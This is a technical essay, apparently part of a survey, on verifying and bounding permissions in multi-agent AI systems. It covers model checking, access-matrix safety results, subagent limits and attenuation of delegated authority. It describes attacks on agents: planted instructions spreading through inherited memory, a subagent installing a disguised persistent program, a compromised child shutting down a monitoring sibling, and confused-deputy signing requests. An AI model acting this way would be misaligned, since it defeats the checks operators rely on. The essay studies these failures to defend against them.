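Some systems consult a solver while the agent works. *MENTOR* (2026) presents a shield that uses LTL to check the order of tool calls and an SMT solver to check their arguments. If a call fails a check, the shield returns advice to the agent. Tools often answer in ordinary language, so a separate labeler must turn their output into facts, and a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict. Agent-C, another system in the survey, applies a solver as the language model generates each call. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%. Task success also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the system replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one. The tests covered only retail and airline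 tasks. Solvers can also help choose permissions. MiniScope, one of the systems reviewed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), uses one to find the smallest set of privileges that a task needs.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, checks a proof that someone has written. Its input is a set of definitions that describe the system, a statement about them, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. A pass means that the statement follows from the definitions, and the statement can cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible number of agents. If the check fails, the tool reports the step that lacks a justification. Unlike a counterexample, this doesn't show whether the statement is false or the proof is unfinished.

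P3 suits this method. At the start there are no children, so P3 holds. The next step is to prove that if P3 holds before a transition, it also holds afterwards. This requires that a parent can give a new subagent only permissions the parent has, and that when a parent loses a permission, its children lose it too. Together, the two steps prove P3 for any number of subagents, whereas a model checker would cover only the number in its model.

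Proofs take expert effort, though language models now do some of the work. According to the survey, DafnyPro, which uses a language model to annotate programs for the automated verifier Dafny, produced correct proofs for 86% of a benchmark. The language model doesn't need to be trusted, because the verifier rejects wrong proofs. People still have to read the definitions and the statement being proved, because the verifier accepts a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement.

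### The language model as an arbitrary chooser

All of these tools need an exact description of the system, and nobody can write one for a language model. The model isn't a finite, deterministic program in any form that a checker could search, and the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. Dantas and colleagues put the number of options for each piece of text at about 100,000, which makes an exhaustive search of the model's outputs infeasible. Most agents also choose later actions only after seeing the results of earlier ones, so there may be no complete plan to check.

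Verification methods usually leave out the language model's reasoning and assume that the model can choose any action it can express at every step. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) models only the tool calls that the language model emits, and assumes that the surrounding software can intercept each one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this idea by treating the language model as an oracle, a function that returns text whenever the program calls it. Its theorems hold for every such function, including the real model. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, the oracle's reply can be a program that calls further agents, up to a fixed depth.

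This pessimistic view of the language model fits the threat. Most of the permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that state a threat model treat the agent itself as the adversary, because of prompt injection and hallucination. If a system passes a check under this view, the result holds even if an attacker controls every word the model produces.

Because the checker assumes that the language model may choose any action, it will reject a system that is safe only because the model behaves sensibly. It also can't prove that the agent ever finishes a task, since the model may always choose something else. Probabilistic methods avoid some of these problems. ProbGuard, for instance, uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, and warns when a violation becomes likely. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37%. Such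 estimates seem a weak basis for checking P1 and P2, because an attacker can choose inputs that look nothing like the past runs.

The arbitrary chooser also needs the right list of actions. If the build agent can run shell commands that reach the internet but the model being checked omits them, the checker will pass P2 no matter how hostile it assumes the language model to be.

### Checking the company's three agents

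The company's model has six facts, so there are 2^6 = 64 conceivable states. The build agent may take any step that its permissions and the monitor allow, in any order. The check relies on the earlier assumptions that the repository and test machines cannot send data outside the network, that the user never pastes the key into a query, and that every merge goes through the monitor. Once *web* is true, it stays true even in a new run of the agent, because of what the branch may contain. Once *key* is true, the model treats the key as possibly present in the build agent, the subagent and the branch.

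Four transitions lead from the starting state to a new state: web text arrives, the build agent reads the key, the subagent starts, or a person approves the branch. The search continues from each of those states and finds 16 states in total. The table lists all 16, and each cell gives the fewest steps needed to reach that state.

| | Neither *child* nor *approved* | *child* | *approved* | *child* and *approved* |
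|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither *web* nor *key*** | 0 (start) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ***web*** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ***key*** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ***web* and *key*** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

*Bad merge* and *leaked* are false in all 16 states, and no transition from any of them makes either one true.

- **P1 holds.** The monitor allows a merge only in the eight states where *approved* is true, so *bad merge* never becomes true.
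- **P2 holds.** The web agent receives only the user's queries and web pages. No transition carries the key to it, so *leaked* never becomes true.
- **P3 holds.** The permissions compared earlier stay the same in the eight states with a subagent, and in the other eight there is no child.

Without the approval rule, the search would find the counterexample to P1 from earlier, which takes only two steps in this model.

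A liveness property fails even with the rule in place. Suppose the company wants a person to approve some change eventually, written `AF approved`. The build agent can start the test subagent, let it finish, and repeat this forever, and nothing in the model makes a person review the branch. The company could assume that someone eventually reviews and approves a change, but the result would then depend on its staff doing so.

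## Why must the creation of subagents be bounded?

The search of the company's model ended after 16 states because only the build agent could start a subagent, and that subagent could not start others. If every agent could start subagents, each new one would add facts to the model, and the checker might never run out of states to check. Limiting the creation of subagents also restricts how far a planted instruction can spread after an attack on one agent succeeds.

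### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a right can ever reach a principal that should not have it. They took the access matrix and added a finite list of commands for changing it. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it performs a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a principal or an object. A command for starting a test subagent could look like this:

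```
command START_TEST(parent, child, repository)
    if read in (parent, repository)
    then
        create subject child
        enter read into (child, repository)
end
```

A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it. Nearly every useful system lets people share something, so Harrison and colleagues suggest first deleting the principals whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on, then checking whether the right can spread without them.

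They proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system. The proof turns the access matrix into a computer. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of instructions. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a principal that owns the next one. The rights that a principal holds over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's current state. With W, X, Y and Z on the tape and the machine in state *q* at the second cell, the matrix contains:

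| Principal | Rights over itself | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | s₂ |
| s₂ | X, *q* | s₃ |
| s₃ | Y | s₄ |
| s₄ | Z, end | nobody yet |

Each instruction of the Turing machine becomes a command that changes a symbol and moves the state to a neighbouring principal. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new principal, so the tape can grow without limit. The right that stands for the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore decide, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

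A chain of agents in which each starts one child has the same shape as this tape, but some such chains may still be checkable. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to detecting ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but someone can still prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous. However, the researchers also show that for one particular protection system, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix, so tailoring the algorithm to the system is not always enough.

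### Restricted cases with an answer

If no command creates anything, the matrix keeps its size. With *g* rights, *s* principals and *o* objects, it has at most 2^(*g* × *s* × *o*) possible contents, so a search through them must end. Harrison and colleagues state that this case is PSPACE-complete, which means that a checker's memory use grows moderately with the size of the matrix, but its running time probably grows exponentially. Every real computer limits the number of objects, so a checker can always reach an answer in practice, though it may take far too long.

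The question is also decidable if every command performs a single operation. Harrison and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, so a leak is easy to confirm once found but probably hard to find. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in part of that proof.

This restriction is too severe for agents. START_TEST needs two operations, one to create the child and one to give it a permission. Sandhu (1992) points out in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that a single operation can create only an empty row, with nothing to connect the child to its parent. A policy then cannot distinguish one parent's children from another's. Forbidding deletion does not help either, because the question stays undecidable even if each command also tests only two cells.

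Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result about the programs that agents run. No algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. The question becomes decidable if the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all limited, and if a checker can recognize the dangerous programs. Removing any of these three limits makes the question undecidable again, and even with all three it can be PSPACE-complete. A permission check avoids part of this difficulty because it need not predict which program the agent will choose.

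### Rules that restore an answer

The take-grant model, introduced by Lipton and Snyder, uses the same few rules for every system. A principal with the "take" right over another may copy any right the other holds. A principal with the "grant" right over another may give it any right of its own. Principals may also create any number of new principals, and the creator can hold both rights over each one. Even so, Sandhu reports that algorithms can decide safety in linear time, so doubling the size of the system roughly doubles the work. If every principal can act, safety depends mostly on whether a path of take and grant rights connects two of them, regardless of which way each right points.

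Creation is the reason that the direction doesn't matter. Suppose the build agent may take rights from the test subagent but may not grant it any. The signing key can still reach the subagent in four steps:

1. The subagent creates a helper and holds the take and grant rights over it.
2. The build agent takes the subagent's grant right over the helper.
3. The build agent grants the helper access to the signing key.
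4. The subagent takes that access from the helper.

This requires both agents to cooperate, which is a reasonable worst case to assume if an attacker's text can reach them both. The model's weakness is that a grant right covers everything its holder has, so the company couldn't use it to let the build agent pass on access to the repository but never to the key.

Deciding safety is also tractable for other fixed sets of rules. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) give an algorithm for the Graham–Denning scheme, an older scheme in which owners can decide who gets access to their objects. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input size. They call it a myth that safety is undecidable in all such schemes.

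Sandhu's approach is more useful for subagents because it restricts creation directly. In his schematic protection model, every principal has a type that never changes, and a list specifies which types may create which others. This list can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each type to the types it may create. The safety question is decidable if the graph has no cycles, but undecidable if arbitrary cycles are allowed. A principal may also create others of its own type if the child never receives more authority than its parent.

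If the graph of which types can create which has no cycles, a chain of creations can't be longer than the number of types. The rules also treat all principals of one type alike, so a checker can use one child to represent many identical siblings. The company's graph has a single arrow, from the build agent to the test subagent. If the fact *child* means that at least one test subagent is running, the 16 states found earlier cover any number of identical test subagents. If test subagents could start build agents, the graph would have a cycle and this argument would no longer work.

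Sandhu's typed access matrix adds types to the matrix of Harrison and colleagues. If creation has no cycles and nothing is ever deleted, safety is decidable but NP-hard. Deciding it takes polynomial time in the ternary model, a version with smaller commands. The condition about deletion is less restrictive than it sounds, because a worst-case check can assume that nobody removed a permission if someone could give it back.

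*Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model*, a paper from 2000, attributes the undecidability mainly to the matrix model's expressive power and to the unlimited number of new objects. The take-grant model allows unlimited creation but is less expressive. A company that wants to write its own detailed permission rules needs to limit creation instead, and its rules about which agents may create which others can determine whether a check ever finishes.

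### How a small tree becomes too large to search

A check that is guaranteed to finish can still take too long. Suppose each agent may start three children, down to a depth of four, with the user's main agent at depth zero. The full tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. If each agent has five privileges that can be on or off, the tree has 605 on-off settings and up to 2^605 possible assignments of privileges. Three agents with the same five privileges have only 2^15, or 32,768, possible assignments.

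| Maximum depth | Agents | Possible privilege assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2^5 = 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 2^20, about 1 million |
| 2 | 13 | 2^65, about 3.7 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 40 | 2^200, about 1.6 × 10^60 |
| 4 | 121 | 2^605, about 1.3 × 10^182 |

These are upper limits, and P3 rules out most assignments because no child may hold more privileges than its parent. For one privilege, let *n*(*d*) be the number of allowed assignments in a tree of depth *d*. A single agent either has the privilege or lacks it, so *n*(0) = 2. In a larger tree, if the top agent lacks the privilege, every agent below lacks it too. If the top agent has it, its three subtrees can vary independently. This gives *n*(*d*) = 1 + *n*(*d* − 1)³, which is about 5.9 × 10^25 at depth four. Five privileges then allow about 7 × 10^128 assignments, still far too many to visit one by one.

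A symbolic checker doesn't have to visit them one by one, and a proof by induction can cover trees of any size. But both depend on regularity in the rules, and there is little of it in a tree where every agent has its own exceptions. Checking the 121 agents separately isn't enough either because, as Franco and Gershenson note, agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together.

### Four failures in agent frameworks

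Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied what happens after an attacker takes control of one agent in a network. In their model, the agents form a tree with a main agent at the root. Each agent has a role, which determines its list of tools and other resources, and a set of capabilities, such as starting a child, ending a child or talking to the user. A child may inherit all, part or none of its parent's memory. It may exist for one task or persist, and it may hold a continuing conversation or just return a result.

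The model has three invariants. In the notation below, *a* is an agent, *b* is another agent, *a*₀ is the main agent and E is the set of parent–child pairs:

```
Termination:  Terminate(a, b) → kill ∈ capabilities(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀)
Memory:       memory(b) ⊆ what b's inheritance mode allows from its parent
Resources:    access(b) ⊆ resources(role(b))
```

An agent may therefore end only its own children, unless it is the main agent. None of the three invariants limits the number of agents or the depth of the tree, so a system could satisfy all three and still grow without limit. The memory invariant also permits full inheritance if someone chooses that mode, and a planted instruction could then pass to the child without violating any invariant.

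Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and compared it with two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. They ran OpenClaw in an isolated container with mostly default settings, but they turned on command-line access. They demonstrated four failures there:

- **Unrestricted memory inheritance.** The main agent had a rule to report a file's contents whenever a certain word appeared. A subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history followed the same rule, although nobody had given it that instruction.
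- **Missing resource control.** Subagents received every tool except four for managing sessions. A subagent with an unrelated starting prompt ran a disguised program and set it to start again at login, and the framework did not intervene.
- **Outdated memory.** The main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, while a subagent changed the file. The record still said "safe" afterwards.
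- **Termination of a sibling.** One subagent reported the price of Bitcoin and another tracked it. When told to end the tracker, the reporter did so without permission from their shared parent.

The outdated-memory test shows a gap between checking a file and relying on the result. Cai and colleagues also argue that a child agent can keep acting on a planted instruction after it is removed from the parent, because the child works from a copy made when it started. This follows from how the framework copies memory, but the shared-file test does not demonstrate it directly.

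These failures make each other worse. Every child can inherit an instruction planted in the parent, and broad access to tools lets each child act on it. Removing the instruction from the parent's memory leaves the children's copies in place. A child under the attacker's control can also shut down a sibling that was monitoring the work, then use its own tools to take over that sibling's job.

| Failure | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
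|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Present | Limited: a child starts from a prompt for its role |
| Missing resource control | Present | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Outdated memory | Present | Present |
| Termination of a sibling | Present | Does not apply: no subagents with continuing conversations |

Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero mostly to their having fewer features, so later versions that add features could fail in the same ways as the other frameworks. They repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors, including OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and all were susceptible, which supports their view that the problem is in the frameworks. But they report demonstrations rather than success rates, so the results do not show how often an attack would work.

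### The proposed registry and revocation log

Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each child agent's capabilities and resources when it starts. A separate component checks every tool call and every attempt to start or end an agent against that record. A parent can't register a child with capabilities or resources that the parent lacks, and only an agent's parent or the main agent can have the right to end it. If a sibling tries to end it, the system holds the request until the parent confirms it.

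The registry is a reference monitor for the agent tree, so it depends on complete mediation, which means checking every action it is meant to control. Cai and colleagues report that in the Bitcoin test, the reporter ended the tracker through its own reasoning, without an explicit kill command. Some component still had to carry out the termination, and the registry would help only if it intercepted that step. Registered permissions never change, so an agent can't talk its way into more authority, but the company also couldn't withdraw a permission from a running subagent without ending it.

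The proposal divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and gives a child only those its role allows. An append-only log records later changes, and before a child uses an inherited segment, it checks whether the parent has revoked it. The parent can revoke a bad segment only after someone notices it, and accurate labelling remains unsolved. The check is also unreliable if the language model performs it, so Cai and colleagues suggest moving it into the software that saves changes. Even then, a child may already have copied the bad instruction into a new note under another label. They explain how these defences would have stopped their demonstrations, but they do not report building or measuring them.

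### Which bounds prevent which failures

Limits on subagents are not interchangeable, and most of them leave an obvious gap.

| Bound | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Endless generations of descendants | Any number of direct children |
| Number running at once | A sudden flood of agents | Endless replacement of finished agents |
| Lifetime | Old children acting on outdated instructions or permissions | Harm before the time runs out |
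| Shared budget | Unlimited total work by the tree | One cheap but harmful action |
| Role | Use of tools unrelated to the child's job | Misuse of the tools that the job requires |
| Inherited memory | Automatic spread of a planted instruction | Hostile text in the task or in what the child reads |

Limits on depth and number together keep the tree finite at any moment. A shared budget can also limit the total number of agents over a whole run, provided that starting one always uses some of it. If the tree may use 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes) and every child uses at least 500, it can never have more than 200 children. Neither kind of limit stops a single child from leaking the signing key. Whether a child can do that depends on its role and what it inherits.

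Subagents are now a standard feature of coding agents, as Willison (2026) notes. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes settings for the coding agent Codex that limit the number of open agent threads and the nesting depth. It gives the defaults as six threads and a depth of one, counting the user's session as zero, so children can't start children of their own unless someone changes the setting. According to Vaughan's (2026) blog post *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, nothing had previously stopped a child from starting further generations indefinitely. Codex also has a time limit for workers that process the rows of a data file.

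If a root agent and its six children can each hold up to five privileges, there are 2^35 ways to assign the privileges, or about 34 billion, which a symbolic checker can handle. But the thread limit counts only open agents, so the formal model must also include anything that finished agents leave behind, such as files or messages.

A later post, Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), describes an optional token budget that all child threads share. Codex aborts the turn when the budget is used up. This limit matters more as people make fewer of the delegation decisions. At the "Ultra" setting, available to eligible accounts, ChatGPT may start subagents on its own, whereas at other settings the user has to ask.

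OpenClaw limits depth differently. By default, its subagents don't get the tool for starting subagents, so a planted instruction can pass from the main agent to its children but not through a long line of descendants. The experiments by Cai and colleagues show that a depth limit is not enough, because all four failures can occur within a single generation.

Codex's defaults limit roles more weakly. A child inherits its parent's sandbox mode and MCP servers unless the developer specifies others. This is compatible with P3, but a child that only needs to search files may also receive tools for changing them. OpenAI advises developers to give each custom agent one clear job and only the tools that match it.

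### Whether bounds make agents less useful

Strict limits can reduce the value of subagents. A coding agent that may start only three children can explore only three possible repairs at once, and it may miss the best one. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, argues for limiting subagents' authority rather than their number. In Wang's proposal, agents may start many children inside a sandbox, where outside controls make the specified harm impossible. The system applies a strict limit only when a child asks for authority to do something irreversible, such as deploying code.

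The limit is a budget δ for the probability of harm, say 5%, shared by the whole tree of agents. Before approving request *i*, a governor outside the agents needs an upper bound *aᵢ* on the probability that the request will cause harm, given everything known so far. It subtracts *aᵢ* from the budget and refuses any request whose bound exceeds what remains. The probability of at least one harmful event is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it can't exceed δ. If the bound for each deployment is 1%, the tree can make at most five, however many agents it has. This guarantee doesn't require a limit on the tree's depth, and it holds even if several child agents fail for the same reason.

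Wang also models what happens without such a budget. Suppose each agent with authority starts *m* sandboxed children on average, and each child receives authority with probability *s*. An average of *ms* children per agent then receive authority. If each agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm anywhere in an unlimited tree is 1.23% when *ms* is 0.6, 9.68% when it is 1, and 51.86% when it is 1.4. When *ms* is above 1, making each agent safer barely helps, because the tree may keep growing forever. At 1.4, cutting the risk per agent from 0.5% to 0.001% still leaves a 51.10% chance of harm.

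In a simulated search for the best of several candidates, drawing on the risk budget only when a child acts allowed 14 candidates instead of five and improved the result by 5.75%. This supports the claim that limiting subagents' authority can reduce performance less than limiting their creation. But both studies are synthetic, and Wang does not claim that they measure the safety of real agents.

The hardest part is finding a valid *aᵢ*. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and half have a 2% chance of causing harm. The average risk is 1%, but if a parent tends to delegate the difficult requests, their true risk may be 2%. An attacker can widen this gap by choosing requests that look safe, so these estimates are as weak a basis for P1 and P2 as ProbGuard's.

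The company can still use the distinction between creating a subagent and giving it authority. It could let the build agent start 50 test subagents on disposable copies of the repository, with no network access and no signing key, while still requiring a person to approve merges. The monitor would still have to treat the subagents' reports as untrusted text, and the company would need to cap how many run at once. Wang keeps separate limits on computing power and concurrency because even harmless sandboxed agents can multiply until they exhaust the machines they run on.

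## Why must authority shrink each time it is delegated?

A test subagent without the signing key can still misuse the key by persuading the build agent to sign something. Suppose the subagent reports that a bug appears only in signed packages and asks for one. The build agent, which can read the key, signs a package and sends it back. Neither agent has stolen a credential or exceeded its own permissions, but the subagent now has a signature that the company never allowed it to make.

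### The confused deputy

The build agent has become a confused deputy, a problem Hardy described in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) retells Hardy's example of a FORTRAN compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory called SYSX. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose BILL, another file in SYSX. The compiler used its own permission to open and overwrite BILL, which the user had no right to change.

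An AI agent can easily end up in the compiler's position, because a requester may influence many of the values it acts on, such as a document's identifier or a customer's account. Checking the agent's credentials won't reveal the problem, because they are valid.

The remedy is to make each request carry its own authority. When the build agent acts on the subagent's report, it should be able to use only the subagent's permissions, which are to read the repository and run tests. It then can't sign a package for the subagent, even though it could sign one for itself.

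This rule would be too strict if requesters could ask only for actions they can perform themselves. A bank customer can't operate the systems that move money between banks, but may ask a payment service to do so. Gallo distinguishes authority to perform an action from authority to cause it, and has each request carry authority to cause the action. The customer has this authority for the payment, but the compiler's user doesn't have it for changes to BILL. The compiler can still write its statistics because it does that on its own behalf, so no user's request has to authorize it.

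In Gallo's model, some component has to decide whether a request caused an action or the agent started it independently. A manipulated agent could pass off a requested action as its own, and Gallo leaves this problem to the enforcement system. Anything in a language model's context may have influenced its output, so the safest choice is probably to treat every action during a task as caused by the request.

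### The subset rule and its proof

Let *S*₁ be the authority that a person gives to the first agent, *S*₂ the authority that this agent passes to the second, and so on. Attenuation requires each set to be a subset of the one before it:

`Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ`

It follows by induction that no agent in the chain ever has authority outside *S*₁.

1. **First agent.** *S*₁ is a subset of itself.
2. **Each further agent.** Suppose *S*ₙ is a subset of *S*₁. By the rule, everything in *S*ₙ₊₁ is also in *S*ₙ, so it is also in *S*₁.

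The proof covers chains of any length and doesn't depend on what the agents decide. The first grant sets an effect ceiling, a set of protected effects that no later hop can enlarge. A permission that one agent drops can't reappear further down the chain. However, authority doesn't have to shrink at every hop, because the rule lets a child receive everything its parent has.

Real grants contain more than a list of actions, and each part needs its own version of the rule. A child's expiry time can't be later than its parent's. Prohibitions work the other way round, since a child must keep all of its parent's prohibitions and may add more. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes a grant as (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), for the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and the forbidden pairs of actions. When a parent delegates, the system combines the parent's grant with the limits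 for the child's role:

`(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)`

The subset test also needs a common vocabulary for permissions. If one service grants "comment" and the next recognizes only "view" and "edit", someone has to map "comment" to one of those two. Gallo adds a translation step but doesn't verify the translation. If the translation turns "comment" into "edit", the child gains authority even though every subset check passes.

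### A chain of three hops

Suppose a programmer asks the build agent to investigate a failing test. The build agent delegates to the test subagent, which asks an existing log reader for help. Each grant has a scope, an expiry time and a limit on further delegations. At each delegation, the system intersects the scopes, takes the earlier expiry time and lowers the remaining limit by at least one.

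| Hop | Requested | Granted scope | Expiry | Further hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer to build agent | Read repository, write branch, run tests; until 17:00; two further hops | Read repository, write branch, run tests | 17:00 | 2 |
| Build agent to test subagent | Read repository, run tests; until 12:00; one further hop | Read repository, run tests | 12:00 | 1 |
| Test subagent to log reader | Read repository, write branch; until 14:00; one further hop | Read repository | 12:00 | 0 |

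The third request exceeds the limit in every column. The scope becomes {read repository, run tests} ∩ {read repository, write branch}, which leaves only permission to read the repository. The programmer's original grant included writing to the branch, but the test subagent never received that permission and can't pass it on. The expiry time stays at 12:00, and the log reader can't delegate further because no hops remain.

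A system could also refuse the third request outright, which would make the mismatch visible immediately. Trimming the request lets the work continue, but the log reader may get halfway through and be unable to finish.

### How credentials carry the rule

Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token, which it shows the service as proof of permission. An OAuth extension, token exchange (RFC 8693), lets an agent trade one token for another before it calls the next service. As Muruaga explains, nested "act" entries in the new token record who is acting for whom, and a "may_act" entry limits who may do so. But the extension doesn't calculate narrower permissions at each exchange. A token could correctly record that the test subagent acts for the build agent, which acts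 for the programmer, and still carry all of the programmer's permissions.

Macaroons are tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued them. The service signs the original token with a secret key. To add a condition, such as "only before noon", the holder uses the current signature as the key for a new signature over that condition, then passes on the token with the new signature in place of the old one. The recipient can add more conditions but can't remove existing ones, because it can't recover the earlier signature.

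A macaroon enforces the subset rule but doesn't prevent every confused deputy. Gallo points out that anyone holding one can use it, even for an unrelated request, unless one of its conditions ties it to the original request. Some other tokens work only for a holder who also has a particular cryptographic key. This stops a thief from using the token, but it would not have stopped Hardy's compiler, which rightfully held its permission.

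Gallo proves that no system can have all three of these features:

- The system decides by looking only at what authority the caller holds.
- An agent may hold authority of its own alongside the authority of a request.
- No request can make an agent use authority that the request lacks.

The proof considers an agent with its own right to write a file and a requester that lacks this right. A check based only on what the agent holds produces the same result whether the agent writes the file for itself or for the requester. If the check allows the write, the agent can become a confused deputy. Gallo keeps the second and third features and makes the decision depend on the chain of steps that led to the action. The proof's result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that making tokens harder to steal is not enough.

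A signed chain records each step of delegation so that the next component can verify it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kernel, a trusted layer between agents and the models, tools and storage they use. Every agent has a signed identity card that covers its developer, code, operator and deployment, and limits which capabilities the agent may have. The kernel holds the agent's private key, so the agent can't sign anything itself. When an agent requests a subagent, the kernel checks that the requested capabilities are within the parent's, enforces a maximum delegation depth, and issues a card that expires no later than the parent's.

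Another option is to look up authority at every call. In Ibrahim and Li's system, a component in front of each tool queries a central engine to check whether the agent currently has a valid chain of delegation. In their tests on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and the mean was 2.2 times the mean for the same system without agents. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to answer, but every protected action depends on the engine being available.

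### Whether signed limits are safer than policies

Zou and colleagues argue that signed limits are safer than policy engines, which compare requests with written rules, because policy engines "fail open" when someone misconfigures them. If a rule is too permissive, the engine grants too much and can't detect the error, because the rule itself defines what is allowed. In AgentKernel, the effective permissions at each stage are only those in both the new grant and the signed limit from the stage before. If an operator mistakenly writes a rule that lets the test subagent merge code, the kernel still blocks the merge because merging is not on the subagent's card.

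The subset rule that Zou and colleagues state for signed cards limits each agent to the access the agent before it had, but it doesn't limit the first grant. Suppose a developer asks for access to every repository when the agent needs only one, and the operator approves. All the signatures are valid, and each subagent may receive the same access. The error goes unnoticed, as it would in a policy engine, because a signature shows who approved a grant but not whether the grant was sensible.

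The contrast with policy engines is also less sharp than Zou and colleagues suggest. A central engine can apply the subset rule too, as Muruaga's does, and it can refuse any request for which information is missing. AgentKernel relies on ordinary code to compare the two sets of capabilities, and a bug in that code could produce a validly signed card that gives a child more capabilities than it should have.

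Signed limits seem most useful when several organizations share a delegation chain, because a mistake by one can't override limits that another has signed. This assumes that nobody steals the registry's card-signing key and that agents can't bypass the kernel. Zou and colleagues have not checked their proofs by machine.

### A budget for damage

Muruaga extends the subset rule from permissions to the damage an agent could do. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1. Each agent has a damage budget, and the system tracks how much of it has been used. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the score fits within the remaining budget. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources never grows from one delegation hop to the next.

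The proof requires a child to inherit its parent's running total of budget used. Suppose a parent has a budget of 0.8 and has used 0.3, so it has 0.5 left. The parent starts a child with a budget of 0.6. If the child inherits the 0.3 already used, it has 0.3 left. If the child's total started at zero, it would have 0.6 left and could reach a resource with a score of 0.55, which its parent can no longer reach.

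The theorem covers only a single chain. If the parent starts two such children, each has 0.3 left, so together they could use 0.6 when the parent had only 0.5. To prevent this, the children need to draw on a shared total, like the token budgets that limit how many subagents a tree can create.

### Two children with harmless permissions

Suppose an agent may read customer records and send email outside the company. It lets one child agent read the records and another send the email. Each child has less authority than its parent, so the chain obeys the subset rule. But if the two children can exchange text, they recreate the dangerous combination of permissions described earlier. Together they can send customer records outside the company, although neither could do so alone.

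Muruaga's system addresses this by forbidding certain pairs of actions. It keeps one record of the types of action that all the agents take during a session. If reading confidential data and sending external email form a forbidden pair, the system blocks whichever comes second. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a secret, writing it to a file and then sending the file to a colleague.

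The theorem about these pairs applies to a list of outcomes to prevent. If each outcome requires at least one particular pair of actions, and the system forbids one such pair for each outcome, then no permitted sequence of actions can produce any of them, because the system would refuse the second action of the pair. The system must check requests one at a time. Otherwise, if one child asks to read while the other asks to send, both checks could run before either action is recorded, and the system would allow both.

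Today's models may resist AgentDojo's attacks on their own, so Muruaga's test software itself inserts the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of attack | Without Muruaga's system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

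On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. The list does little against attacks that need only one permitted action, and 60.4% of those succeeded even with the full list.

With the protection in place, the share of AgentDojo runs in which the agent completed the user's task fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions. The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls, not counting time spent on the network or the language model.

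Muruaga wrote the lists separately for each benchmark domain. The zeros therefore show that the system enforces a good list, but a company may not be able to write one. Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants to get around the system, and it blocked 23. The other variant read the data in one session and sent it in another, which worked because the record of actions restarts with each session.

### Whose authority an action uses

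Long chains make it hard to tell which person authorized an action. Ibrahim and Li prove that their engine lets an agent use a resource only if the agent has a chain of delegation from someone who may use it and an active session in the right part of the organization. An agent therefore can't gain access without such a delegation, however long the chain is. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person at the start of the chain made the current request. Suppose Alice and Bob work in the same department and both delegate to one agent, but only Bob may see the salary folder. While the agent works for Alice, it can meet both requirements through Bob's delegation. It could then open the folder for Alice and become a confused deputy without violating the theorem.

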